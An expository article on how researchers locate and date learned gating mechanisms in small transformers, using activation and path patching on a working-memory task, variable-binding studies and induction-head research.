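# Detecting when a neural network learns a gating mechanism during training

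## What a learned gate is and what it means to acquire one

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are tuned on examples during training. Information moves through the network as numbers that each part receives, changes and passes on. A gate is a part whose state depends on the input and controls whether the network stores, reads or passes on some other piece of information. Engineers design gates into some kinds of network, but in other kinds, some parts come to work as gates during training without being designed to. Researchers who study these learned gates try to find where they are in the network and when in training they appeared. It is hard to say when a gate appeared because "the network has learned a gate" can mean several things.

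### Gates and gating policies

The simplest gate is a multiplication:

output = *g*(context) × signal

The signal is the number passing through the network. The context is whatever other information the gate responds to, and *g* turns that context into a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the signal. The signal passes unchanged at 1, is weakened at 0.3, and is blocked at 0. *Humanoid Cognitive Robots That Learn by Imitating* describes gates like this in a robot control system. The controller sets one gate to 1 to make the robot's working memory store the identity and location of an object in view, and to 0 to make it ignore the object. A fixed multiplier of 0.3 would not count as a gate, because it weakens every input equally, whatever the context.

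A traveller in a railway station hears a series of announcements, each with a destination and a platform number, and remembers the platform only when the destination is her own. The platform number is the signal and the destination is the context. Her rule, "remember the platform if the train is mine", is a gating policy, the learned rule that determines when a gate opens and for what. A gate can work and still follow a bad policy. A traveller who remembered whichever platform she heard most clearly would also have a gate, but she would often remember the wrong platform.

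Researchers also use "routing" to mean moving information from one position or component to another depending on the input. Gating permits or blocks that movement.

### Where the terms come from

Much of the vocabulary comes from theories of human working memory, the small store that holds information briefly while a person uses it. Models of working memory had long failed to explain what controls its contents, and often assumed something like a little person inside the head who chose what to store. O'Reilly and Frank (2006), in *Making working memory work*, tried to replace the little person with a learning mechanism. They built a computational model of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. In such models, separate clusters of prefrontal neurons serve as memory addresses, and signals from the basal ganglia open or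 close access to them.

The models have two kinds of gating. Input gating controls what enters memory and under which address. Output gating controls which stored item the system reads for the present decision. If the traveller is also listening on behalf of a friend who is going somewhere else, she has to remember two platform numbers. Storing each number correctly is input gating, and picking the friend's number when the friend asks where to go is output gating. Brown University (2014), reporting an experiment on output gating in people, said the two together let someone keep to a course of action, such as finishing a phone call, while still considering context when planning what to do next.

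The traveller can answer her friend only because she remembered each number by its role, "mine" or "hers". Role addressability means that the role alone is enough to retrieve the item. Someone who has just met several people does the same thing when they look at one face and recall the name.

Output gating is arguably more demanding than input gating. In the models described in *Is There Evidence for a Rostral-Caudal Gradient in Fronto-Striatal Loops*, input gating only requires the basal ganglia to forward information to the cortex that will hold it, whereas output gating requires a higher region to identify the context first so that a lower region can select the right response.

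The two rules are also hard to learn together. A rule for reading from memory is useless until memory holds something worth reading, and storing something does not help until another part of the network reads it. It is also hard to tell from a wrong answer which rule was at fault. Modellers call this the credit assignment problem, and it is one reason a network might make little visible progress for a while and then improve quickly once the two rules work together. Whether networks learn gates this way is an empirical question.

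### Built-in gates and emergent gates

The best-known built-in gates belong to the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a design from 1997 that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory along with it. In its usual form, the memory changes at each step according to

new memory = *f* × old memory + *i* × candidate

where *f* (the forget gate) and *i* (the input gate) are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current item and its own previous state. Another gate controls how much of the memory the rest of the network receives. The designer chose where these gates sit and what they multiply. Training determines when they open. So an LSTM has a built-in gate but a learned gating policy.

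The same goes for a mixture-of-experts network, which contains many sub-networks called experts and a router that scores them for each piece of text and sends the text to the few with the highest scores. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, give the language model DeepSeek-V3 as an example. They add that some models, including Llama 3, have gated units in the blocks that process each position of a text separately. So, strictly speaking, only rather plain networks have no built-in gate. But a gate that acts within a single position is not dedicated to choosing which earlier item to store or read, and researchers have looked for that kind of control in networks that were not built with it.

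This difference matters for determining when a network learned a gate. In an LSTM, a researcher can read the input gate's value at any point in training and watch the policy develop. An emergent gate has no labelled part to read. Before dating it, the researcher has to find the components that perform the gating, usually in the finished network, and argue that "gate" is the right description of them.

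### Training, and why attention can act as a gate

Training proceeds in steps. At each step, the network makes predictions on a batch of examples. The training procedure then computes the loss, a number that is larger when the predictions are worse, and adjusts every parameter slightly to lower it. A run can take thousands or millions of steps. A graph of the loss over these steps often shows plateaus, where the loss barely falls, and sometimes an abrupt change, which many papers call a phase transition.

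To study a run afterward, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at particular steps. If they save one every thousand steps, they can place an event only to within a thousand steps. They also repeat the run with different random seeds, because the same design trained on the same data can end up with a different internal solution. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting values of the parameters.

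The networks in which people have mostly looked for emergent gates are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer handles text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it moves information between their positions by means of attention heads. At each position a head computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers that it obtains by multiplying the position's current contents by a learned matrix. To decide how much position *t* should read from position *j*, the head compares the query at *t* with the key at *j*:

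score(*t*, *j*) = (query at *t* · key at *j*) / √*d*

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and *d* is the length of the lists. A function called softmax then raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. The head's output at *t* is the sum of the values it can read, each multiplied by its weight. In a language model, a head can read only from the current position and earlier ones.

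Each term in that sum has the form of the gate formula. The weight acts as *g*, the value is the signal, and the context enters through the query and the key. Suppose there are three positions to read from. If their scores are equal, each gets a weight of one third and the head averages their values. If the scores are 4, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and the head nearly shuts out the last two positions. The change between these cases is gradual. A lead of 1 gives the favoured position a weight of 0.58, and a lead of 2 gives it 0.79. Because the weights always sum to 1, closing one path opens others.

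Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* that the split between keys and queries suits the two kinds of gating in the brain models. A network could do input gating by marking an item with a suitable key when it arrives, and output gating by fetching it later with a matching query. The parallel is limited because a transformer keeps every earlier position within reach. An item that the network "did not store" is still there, under a key that no later query matches.

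Attention can act as a gate, but whether a network learns to use it that way depends on what the training task demands. The network has to learn a policy for gating, even though the multiplication is present from the first step of training. In an expanded version of the same study, Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a memory task and on an easier variant in which each address had a separate set of symbols. The easier task does not require flexible storage and retrieval, and the networks learned it without developing either kind of gating.

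### Four things that "acquiring a gate" can mean

A circuit is the set of components and connections that carry out a given computation. Ablation means replacing a component's contribution with zero or an average to see what depends on it. Activation patching means replacing the numbers a component produces on one input with those it produced on another, to see whether the network's output changes to match the other input.

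Suppose a transformer must keep one symbol under each of two labels, follow instructions to store or ignore new symbols, and compare each new symbol with the one it holds under the same label. At least four separate events could count as the moment it acquires a gate.

Acquiring a gate can mean that its parts form, as when an attention head begins to produce keys that encode the label and the instruction along with the symbol. A researcher can test for this by training a simple classifier to recover the label from the keys, but success shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues also describe cases in which an algorithm persists through training while the components that implement it change, so a particular head may not have formed when the network first gained the ability.

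A learned gate should also respond to the right cue. Changing "store" to "ignore" should make the later attention weight on that symbol fall to near zero, and changing something irrelevant should leave the weight unchanged. A head can have all the necessary information in its keys and still spread its attention almost evenly because its queries do not yet match them.

The output may come to depend on the gate. A head can open and close at the right times without affecting the final answer, for instance because later parts of the network do not yet use the head's output, or because memorised answers still outweigh it. Only an intervention can show whether the answer depends on the gate. If patching the gate flips the answer as the gating account predicts, the answer depends on it at that checkpoint. An ablation that has no effect is less conclusive, since another component may be able to do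 the same job.

Finally, performance improves, meaning the loss falls or accuracy rises. This is by far the easiest event to record, but also the least closely related to the gate. In the task that Soni and colleagues used, a crude rule that ignores whether the stored symbol is still the current one gets 80% of the answers right. Some of their networks got at least 94% right but failed the tests for a gating mechanism.

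These events need not happen at the same time. In a hypothetical run, the parts might exist by step 2,000, respond to the cue by step 5,000 and control the output by step 9,000, with the loss falling steeply at step 10,000. An acquisition date is the step, or interval of steps, at which someone says the network learned the mechanism. Without a stated criterion, any of these four steps could be the acquisition date. Real runs show similar gaps. Barez and colleagues report findings that attention structures for grammar formed before scores on a grammar test improved, and that circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before performance improved rapidly.

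There are three views on how such results bear on when a network learns a gate. One is that a sudden fall in loss marks when this happens. Soni and colleagues take this view. In many of their runs, the loss dropped sharply just as the patching tests began to succeed, and they interpreted this as the network "suddenly learning a gating mechanism". The best-known induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking back to its earlier occurrence, also formed in a short window that coincided with an abrupt gain in ability.

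Another view holds that the mechanism forms earlier, before its effects are visible. Its main support comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to handle new ones. Researchers who worked out the final algorithm in such networks devised progress measures, which track how far the mechanism has formed, and found that it grew steadily throughout the plateau. Performance on new examples jumped late because memorisation had been masking the mechanism. This finding is compatible with a sudden fall in loss, and even with a sudden change in what the output depends on, but it conflicts with the claim that the parts form when the loss falls.

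The remaining view is that the apparent date depends on what researchers measure and how often. A score that counts only fully correct answers can jump while the probability the network assigns to the right answer rises smoothly, and widely spaced checkpoints can make a gradual change look sudden. Barez and colleagues accept that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps, but not all, since sharp changes also appear in continuous measures and in networks' internal representations.

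## How patching reveals a gate in a trained transformer

Soni and colleagues at Brown University provide the most direct demonstration that a trained transformer contains a gate. They trained small transformers on a memory task, edited chosen parts of the networks' internal state, and checked whether the answers changed as they would if the network contained a gate. The April 2026 version of their paper keeps the analysis from the 2024 conference paper by Traylor, Merullo and colleagues and adds control tasks and tests on new material.

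### The task and the network

Psychologists use the reference-back task to study how people update working memory. A person sees symbols one at a time and says whether each one matches the symbol held in memory for its category. A cue indicates whether to store the new symbol afterwards or leave memory unchanged.

In the text version, each step consists of four tokens: an instruction (store or ignore), a register (0 or 1), a symbol, and the answer (same or different). A register is a named slot, and its name serves as the role under which the network has to find the symbol again. The answer compares the new symbol with whatever the register holds when the symbol arrives. The instruction takes effect only after that, so the network has to make the comparison even on an "ignore" step. Here are four steps that the researchers used as their main illustration, with the register contents worked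 out alongside:

| Step | Instruction | Register | Symbol | Right answer | Register 0 afterwards | Register 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | store | 0 | 5 | different | 5 | starting symbol |
| 2 | store | 1 | 3 | different | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | store | 1 | 4 | different | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | ignore | 1 | 4 | same | 5 | 4 |

Each register starts with a symbol in it. Neither starting symbol matches the incoming one, so the first two answers are "different". At step 3, symbol 4 arrives for register 1, which holds symbol 3, so the answer is "different" again, and symbol 4 then replaces symbol 3. At step 4, the new symbol matches the stored one. The network does not receive the last two columns as input, so it has to work out the current contents from the earlier steps.

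The full sequences have ten steps. A network that always answered "different" would score 66%. The best shortcut the researchers tried, the crude rule that scores 80%, was to answer "same" whenever the sequence contains another "store" step with the same register and symbol. If step 4 had brought symbol 3, this rule would have answered "same" because of step 2, although register 1 no longer held that symbol.

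Soni and colleagues wanted the smallest network that could learn the task. A transformer processes text in layers, each containing several attention heads and passing its results to the next. Theirs has two layers, numbered 0 and 1, with two heads in each. It leaves out the other processing blocks that usually sit between layers of attention and has only a final linear step that turns the result into a score for each possible token. They trained it on 100,000 sequences, 60 times each, and computed the loss only on the answers. For close study, they picked one network that got every test answer right.

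Information can take few routes through such a small network. A symbol's position initially holds only the symbol and its place in the sequence. The instruction and the register are at the two preceding positions, and they can reach the symbol's position only through the heads of layer 0. In the trained network, 85.8% of the attention in layer 0 goes to the relevant information within the same step. After layer 0, each symbol's position holds a rough summary of the whole step, and layer 1 computes its keys and queries from these summaries.

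### From attention weights to path patching

The attention weights in layer 1 already look like those of a gate. Averaged over the test set, keys from "ignore" steps received 0.4% of the attention and keys from "store" steps received 86.8%. Keys for the register in question received 92.5%, and keys for the other register received 3.3%. The most recent step that stored a symbol in the register in question received 70.2%.

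These shares are only correlations, so they do not show which part of a step drew the attention. To find out, the researchers had to change one thing at a time.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model completing "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" reveals which parts of the model deal with the landmark. The patch preserves what the two sentences share, such as being in English and being about a location. Zero ablation, which sets the same activations to zero, would disturb everything they encode.

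An ordinary patch still affects every later component that reads the altered numbers, so its effect may reach the output by several routes. Path patching restricts it to one connection. The component whose output the researcher alters is the sender, and the component that receives the altered output is the receiver. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, developed the technique on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, to study how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Applied to a pair of inputs that differ in one token, the "clean" and the "corrupted" input, it goes like this:

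1. Run the network on both inputs and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the clean input again, but replace the sender's output with the one from the corrupted run and hold all the other heads at their clean values.
3. Record the key, query or value that the receiver would compute under these conditions.
4. Run the clean input a last time with only that recorded key, query or value in place, and let everything after it proceed normally.
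5. See whether the answer now fits the corrupted input or still fits the clean one.

In the Brown study, the sender is always the pair of heads in layer 0 and the receiver is always the pair in layer 1. No heads lie between them, so holding other heads fixed has little effect. It matters in GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers, so other heads can lie between the sender and the receiver.

Patching into queries had already revealed something close to output gating in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found a group of heads that write into the queries of the name-copying heads, steering them away from the name that occurs twice. When they replaced this group's outputs with ones that pointed to the wrong name, the model's raw score for the right name went from an average of 3.56 above the wrong name's score to 3.16 below it.

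### Keys for input gating, queries for output gating

A made-up example shows why editing a key and editing a query should have different effects. Suppose every key in layer 1 consists of two numbers, one for each register. Both are 0 if the step said "ignore". If it said "store", the number for its register is positive, and larger for later steps. Steps 1 to 3 then might have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). Let the query at step 4 be (0, 4) when the step names register 1 and (4, 0) when it names register 0. Leaving out the scaling by √*d* and the attention that step 4 pays to itself, the attention formula gives:

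| Edit | Scores for steps 1, 2, 3 | Attention weights | Symbol read | Answer at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 4, 8 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 | 4 | same |
| key of step 3 becomes (0, 0), as if "ignore" | 0, 4, 0 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 3 | different |
| key of step 3 becomes (2, 0), as if register 0 | 0, 4, 0 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 3 | different |
| query becomes (4, 0), as if register 0 | 4, 0, 0 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 5 | different |

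The real network has longer keys and queries and less tidy attention, but it responded to these three edits in the same way. To test input gating, Soni and colleagues changed "store" to "ignore" at step 3 and patched only the layer-1 keys of that step. Attention moved away from the step, and the answer became "different". The key therefore acts as an input gate by controlling whether the network can retrieve the symbol later.

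The next patch, again only to the keys, changed the register at step 3 from 1 to 0. Attention went back to symbol 3 from step 2, now the most recent symbol under register 1. So the key also carries the address, as role addressability requires.

To test output gating, the researchers left the earlier steps alone and changed the register at step 4, patching only the query. The step holding the right symbol had received 74.1% of the attention before the patch. Attention then shifted to the symbol stored under the other register, symbol 5 in this sequence, and the answer changed accordingly. Patches like these worked on every test example. The researchers attribute this to the task being simple and free of noise, and it also helped that they had chosen a network with perfect accuracy.

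All three edits turn "same" into "different", but an edit that only broke the comparison might also produce "different", the more common answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a similar problem, in which a patch that does indiscriminate damage can look successful because it lowers the model's confidence in its previous answer.

Two further edits make this explanation unlikely. In the first, the researchers patched the keys to change the register at step 2. This should make no difference, since step 3 overwrites register 1 anyway. Attention did not move, and the answer remained "same". In the second, they put symbol 4 into step 1 and redirected the query to register 0. If the query selects a register, the network should then find a match there. It did answer "same", which a broken comparison would not explain.

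Changing the instruction or the symbol at step 4 and patching the query had no effect on attention, and no edit to the query made the network attend to an "ignore" step. This fits the account that a query can reach only what an earlier key has made available. Soni and colleagues acknowledge that keys and queries always work together, because attention depends on their product, but they claim that changing a key makes one item unavailable, while changing a query selects another item.

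Edits to registers and instructions leave two parts of the computation unexplained. The made-up example picks step 3 over step 2 because its keys grow with time. The real network also needs some preference for recent steps, presumably based on the position information it receives, but the edits do not isolate that preference. They also do not explain how the network compares the two symbols once it has found the right one.

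### Scoring the patches, and the score of a network without a gate

To test more networks, and to test them during training, the researchers turned the patches into a score. Traylor and colleagues set out the criterion in the 2024 paper. Take each test example and make the corrupted copy, and keep the pair only if the corruption reverses the right answer. For input gating, change "store" to "ignore" in the step that supplied the register's current symbol, and patch only that step's keys. For output gating, change the register in the step that the network is answering, and patch only the query for that answer. Then

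patched-subtask accuracy = (pairs in which the patched answer is the right answer to the corrupted sequence) / (all pairs kept)

Each kind of gating has its own score. The test is deliberately narrow: the patch changes only one step's keys or one query, so a network can pass only if it gates in the same place as the network the researchers analyzed first.

This is a special case of interchange intervention accuracy. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding mechanisms in language models, defines it as the proportion of examples in which an edit to the network produces the same output as the corresponding edit to a hypothesised algorithm. Here the algorithm is a pair of registers with rules for storing and reading.

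A network with no gate does not necessarily score 0%. Suppose that the right answer to the corrupted sequence is "same" in a fraction *s* of the pairs. A network that always answers "different", whatever the input and whatever the patch, gets credit for all the others and scores 1 − *s*. One that always answers "same" scores *s*. More generally, a network that answers "different" with probability *q*, without regard to the input, can expect

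*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*s*

If the pairs are evenly mixed, *s* is one half and the result is 50% for any *q*. If 30 pairs in 100 change to "same", a network that always outputs "different" scores 70%.

The pairs could easily lean toward "different" as the correct answer. Changing "store" to "ignore" usually brings back an older symbol, and with dozens of symbols, this is more likely to break a match than to create one. Early in training, a network is also likely to favour "different" because that answer is right more often. Both effects would push the score of a network without a gate above 50%. The lowest score that Soni and colleagues report is 49%, which is no sign of a half-formed gate, because a network that did not use its input would score about the same on an evenly mixed set.

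A similar result occurred in a much larger network. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used a method that searches a language model for internal variables matching a proposed algorithm, and as a check applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model with random parameters. The random model got almost nothing right on the task, yet the best match had an interchange intervention accuracy of 69%, close to the 66% available from always giving the most frequent label. The search had found a direction that pushed the output towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between the cases. This method is more likely to find a match by chance than the Brown patches, which fix their target in advance, but both have a baseline above zero.

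A network that has learned the task can also score lower than an untrained one. If it answers perfectly by a route the patch does not affect, it keeps giving the answer to the clean sequence and scores 0%. This makes it hard to compare scores from different points in training.

Splitting the score by direction would help. A network that always answers "different" would score 100% on the pairs where the answer should change to "different" and 0% on the rest, which would make it clear that the network isn't using a gate. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) argues more generally that reporting interchange intervention accuracy as a single number hides how failures are spread over the inputs.

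Failed patches are harder to interpret than successful ones because networks often do the same computation in more than one place. The Brown network keeps a second summary of each step at the answer's position, although the researchers found that this did not affect their analysis. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues removed the three main heads that copy the name, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. A low patched-subtask accuracy may therefore mean that the network has no gate, that its gate is somewhere else, or that it has a backup gate.

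Even a perfect score means only that changing the chosen path is enough to change the answer, not that other paths contribute little. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) use a stricter test. They patch every path that is unimportant under a hypothesis and measure how far the network's behaviour departs from the original. On their scale, 0% means that the hypothesis does no better than assuming that none of the paths matter. When they tested a standard account of induction heads in a two-layer transformer, their initial set of paths explained only 28.2% of the behaviour, and a larger set 48.6%, even though each path in the account was plausible. The Brown researchers had a much simpler task and far fewer possible paths, so a large unexplained remainder is less likely there, but patched-subtask accuracy would not reveal one.

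### Networks that did not need a gate

Attention always multiplies values by weights, so these patches might succeed in any transformer that had learned a similar task. To check, Soni and colleagues used the easier task with a separate set of symbols for each register, which earlier work on brain-inspired networks had used for a similar purpose. Because each symbol belongs to only one register in this task, the network can find the right item without using the register's name.

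The easier task has two variants, which differ in where the ignored symbols come from. In "ignore separated", they come from a set of their own, so the network can learn to ignore those symbols without using the instruction. In "ignore integrated", they come from the registers' own sets. The network may need to store the same symbol at one time and ignore it at another, so it needs the instruction, though it still doesn't need the register's name.

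Networks trained with separate ignored symbols scored poorly on both patches. Those trained with shared ignored symbols learned input gating but showed no sign of output gating. This is stronger evidence than a general failure on the easy tasks, because the networks learned only the kind of gating their task required. It also suggests that the two patches measure different things, since a network can pass one and fail the other.

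A network that distinguishes the registers by their symbols will not react when only the register's name changes, so it will fail the output-gating test even if it selects what to read quite well by some other cue. The control therefore rules out only a gate that responds to the register's name. Role addressability depends on that kind of gate, because the role has to work for any symbol.

### Unseen pairings and a third register

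A network with separate mechanisms for roles and contents should be able to handle combinations absent from its training data. To test this, the researchers allowed certain symbols to appear with only one of the two registers during training. They then tested the networks on sequences that mixed familiar and unfamiliar pairings.

| Training | Accuracy on unseen pairings | Accuracy on familiar pairings |
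|---|---|---|
| Full task, 5% of symbols held out | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Full task, 60% of symbols held out | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Separate symbol sets, ignore integrated | 77.2% | 94.6% |
| Separate symbol sets, ignore separated | 88.6% | 80.8% |

The second row tests whether the better result came from more variety in training. With 5% held out, training paired each register with 49 symbols, compared with only 25 in the ignore-integrated variant. Holding out 60% cut the number to 35, but the networks still learned to gate and did much better on unseen pairings than either control.

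Performance in the two control rows does not consistently follow the amount of gating, though. The ignore-integrated networks had input gating and did worse on unseen pairings than networks with no gating at all. The ignore-separated networks did worse on familiar pairings than on unseen ones. Soni and colleagues suspect that these networks rely on memorisation, which breaks down when unfamiliar elements appear anywhere in the sequence, and leave the odd reversal to future work.

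The comparison is also confounded because the groups differ in their training data as well as in whether they have gates. Networks trained on the full task had seen many symbols under both registers, even with 60% held out, while the controls had never seen any symbol under both. A cleaner test would compare networks with high and low patching scores that were trained on identical data. The study's 20 networks that differ only in their random seeds would suit this test, but the researchers used them mainly to relate gating to accuracy and the loss curve.

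They also asked whether a gate learned on one task helps with a harder one. The harder task added a third register and proved surprisingly difficult. Networks trained on it from scratch levelled off at 95.4%, and training twice as long made no real difference. They attribute this to the credit assignment problem, since each extra register adds to what the network must learn about both storing and reading. A shortage of storage cannot be the reason, because a transformer has access to every earlier step.

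Networks that had first learned the full two-register task did much better, passing 95% on three registers within the first few passes through the data and ending with the highest scores on both patching tests. Training first on separate symbol sets helped far less. This comparison addresses the alternative explanation that early training only makes the network familiar with the symbols and the format, because the control networks had that advantage too. The results are averages over 22 random seeds for each condition, so they do not depend on a single network. As in the other experiment, however, the comparison is weakened because the two kinds of early training differ in more than whether they produce a gate.

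In the three-register networks, input-gating scores were generally lower than output-gating scores. This is the opposite of what one would expect from theories in which output gating is more demanding, and from human experiments that the researchers cite. But the two tests corrupt different tokens and keep different pairs, so a network with no gate could score higher on one than on the other. Until someone measures how such a network scores on each test, the difference does not show that input gating was harder to learn.

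## The case that a sudden fall in loss marks the learning of the gate

If a network learns its gate when its loss suddenly falls, researchers could find out when it learned the gate from the loss curve alone, which every training run already produces. The most direct evidence that the two coincide comes from the 20 networks that Soni and colleagues trained on the two-register memory task. These networks differed only in their random seeds.

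### The 20 runs on the memory task

After training, five of the 20 networks got every test answer right, and the other 15 got between 94% and 99.99% right. The researchers ran their two patching tests, one on the keys and one on the queries, during training and plotted the scores next to the training loss.

In many runs, the loss dropped steeply and both patching scores rose steeply at the same time. Soni and colleagues interpret this drop as the sudden learning of a gate. Three of the five perfect networks reached 100% on both tests and levelled off before training was half over. Networks without such a sharp drop took longer to fit the task and did not reach high patching scores.

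Patched-subtask accuracy counts right answers, but getting better at the task isn't enough to raise it. The slow learners eventually reached at least 94% on the task, yet their patching scores stayed low. The networks that passed the patching tests tended to be the ones that had improved suddenly, as one would expect if learning the gate makes loss fall steeply and learning rules of thumb makes it fall gradually.

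Soni and colleagues don't say how many runs they mean by "many", though, and they plot only ten: the five perfect networks and five picked at random from the rest. Two of the perfect networks did not readily reach 100% on both patching tests, although they made no mistakes on the task itself. These two may have a gate that the patches don't reach, or they may solve the task without one.

Soni and colleagues also judged by eye that the two curves moved together. Each run made 60 passes through its training data, so one pass takes up 2 millimetres on a graph 12 centimetres wide. If the patching score rose a full pass before or after the loss fell, the two changes would look almost simultaneous. A simple measurement would be to subtract the step at which the loss has completed half its drop from the step at which the patching score has completed half its rise. Doing this for all 20 runs would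 show whether one change tends to come first. The researchers report no such lead or lag.

The claim has also become stronger without new runs to support it. In the 2024 paper, Traylor and colleagues concluded that the network had learned "a component of the gating policy" when the loss fell, and left the cause of the sudden change to future work. The 2026 version says that the network learned a gating policy at that time. The older wording fits the evidence better, because the patches do not test the preference for recent symbols or the comparison itself.

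Both versions draw a parallel with work by Frank and Badre (2012) on models of the brain's gating circuits. Networks that learned a hierarchical gating policy, in which one gate depends on another, did better on a hierarchical task. People improved sharply when they discovered the policy. This makes sudden learning of a gate more plausible in general, but it is weak evidence about when a transformer learns one.

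### Sudden jumps in looking up variables

More detailed evidence comes from a network that learned to look up the values of variables. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on sequences that assign numbers to letters and end with a sum to compute, such as b = 17, c = 4, b + 19. The sums wrap around at 59, as hours do at 12. To compute the sum, the network has to find the number assigned to b, which is a case of role addressability. The sequences contain no instruction to ignore an assignment, so the network mainly needs something like output gating.

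In the trained network, each assigned number first takes in the letter in front of it, and the final equals sign takes in the two items to be added. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to numbers that carry a matching letter and copies them. A later block does the addition.

The network learned to add plain numbers within the first 5,000 steps. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, its accuracy on sums containing letters rose sharply. Just before the jump, when a sum contained one letter and one number, the equals sign attended to the number but not to the letter, and the second layer matched each letter to itself only weakly. Just after the jump, the equals sign attended to both items and the matching was strong. The researchers therefore located a change in the routing to within 100 steps, and they saw it in the attention and the parameters as well as in the answers.

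A second jump, between steps 14,500 and 16,000, fixed the network's complete failure on sums of two letters with b in second place. Exoo and colleagues had kept certain letters out of certain places in the sum during training, to test whether the network could handle them there anyway. The equals sign had attended too weakly to b in the first layer to retrieve b's number in the second. As its attention to b grew, these errors disappeared. (The researchers write that training never put b second, but they describe the data as excluding b from first place, so one of the two statements must be a mistake.) Anyone dating this routing circuit would have to decide whether it counts as learned at step 5,400, when it worked for most sums, or at step 16,000, when it also worked for these.

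Exoo and colleagues analyzed only one run closely, but a second run showed the same two jumps at different times, which makes the jumps less likely to be a fluke of one seed. In the second run, the troublesome letter was k, on the left of the sum. However, not all of the circuit appeared suddenly. By the end of the first phase, a simple classifier could already recover the right letter from a number's position about 80% of the time. Information about the letters had largely reached the numbers' positions before the jump, and the network's ability to use it then improved quickly.

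Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied a harder version of the problem in a much larger network, with 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters. The network's input is a 17-line program in which each line but the last sets a letter equal to a digit or to another letter. The last line names the letter whose value the network must give. If the program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, the network has to follow three assignments to find that z is 8, while ignoring other chains of assignments.

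Training went through three phases. At first, the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and it got about 12% right. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, and later to 99%. Wu and colleagues connect the second jump with a systematic mechanism for following assignments.

The network jumped to 56% by learning to answer with the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second, not by learning such a mechanism. This shortcut works fairly often because long chains tend to begin near the top of the program. The network got over 90% right when the answer was on the first line. So a network can improve very suddenly by learning a shortcut, and a researcher who saw only the accuracy curve could not tell which jump, if either, came from learning a gate. The network kept the first-line shortcut to the end of training and built the more general mechanism on top of it.

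The second jump is hard to date. In their text, Wu and colleagues give the second phase as steps 1,200 to 14,000 and the third as steps 34,000 to 105,400, and they place the jump from 56% to 99% in the third. In their graphs, however, they mark the start of this transition at step 14,000. The most likely explanation is that the gaps between the phases are the transitions, since the text also has the first phase end at step 800 and the second begin at step 1,200. If so, the first jump took about 400 steps and the second took up to 20,000, almost a fifth of the run. A reader could therefore date the acquisition to either step 14,000 or step 34,000.

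Wu and colleagues also patched the network at different points in training, using activations it produced on a copy of the program with a different digit at the start of the chain. For programs with one assignment to follow, the patches had reached high success rates by step 60,000. Success came later for two assignments. For three or four, it came later still and the rates were lower. The mechanism therefore seems to have developed over tens of thousands of steps, even though accuracy jumped.

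These patches trace a value along its route, but they don't quite test what determines that route. Changing the address would test the gate more directly. The researchers did something like this in the finished network by swapping only the part of the activations that encodes a variable's name, and the swap worked 87% of the time. They don't report the same test for earlier checkpoints, so it can't show when the network learned the gate.

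Unlike the other studies, *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) explicitly defines a jump, as a gain in accuracy of more than 2.5 percentage points within 100 steps. Its two-layer network sees four labelled items and has to label a fifth, using the examples to work out which of three possible sets of labels applies. Accuracy rose in three jumps, first to a plateau of 30–40%, then to about 75%, then to 100%.

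Minegishi and colleagues measured how the network divided its attention and found that the shares changed at nearly the same time as each jump. On the first plateau, the network attended only to the item in question. On the second, it also attended to the labels in the examples, which let it rule out some answers. With the third jump, the first layer began to combine each label with its item, and the second layer used the combined pairs. These shares measure where a head attended, but not whether the answer depended on that attention.

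When the researchers gave each layer several heads, accuracy rose more smoothly, but the attention measures still changed abruptly. The overall gain was smoother because different heads could specialise in different circuits in parallel. This is a problem for using the loss curve as a detector, since a network can reorganise its attention suddenly without a visible jump in performance. A visible jump can also be misleading, as the network that Wu and colleagues trained made one without learning to follow variables.

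### Induction heads and the smeared key

This way of reading loss curves owes a lot to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers followed 34 transformer language models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters, to study induction heads. If a text has mentioned "Ada Okafor" and "Ada" comes up again, an induction head makes "Okafor" a likelier next word.

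This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Okafor" also carries the information that "Ada" came before it. The later one, the induction head, attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current token and copies the token there. The two heads resemble the two halves of the gate in the memory task, because one attaches an address to an item and the other uses the address to retrieve it.

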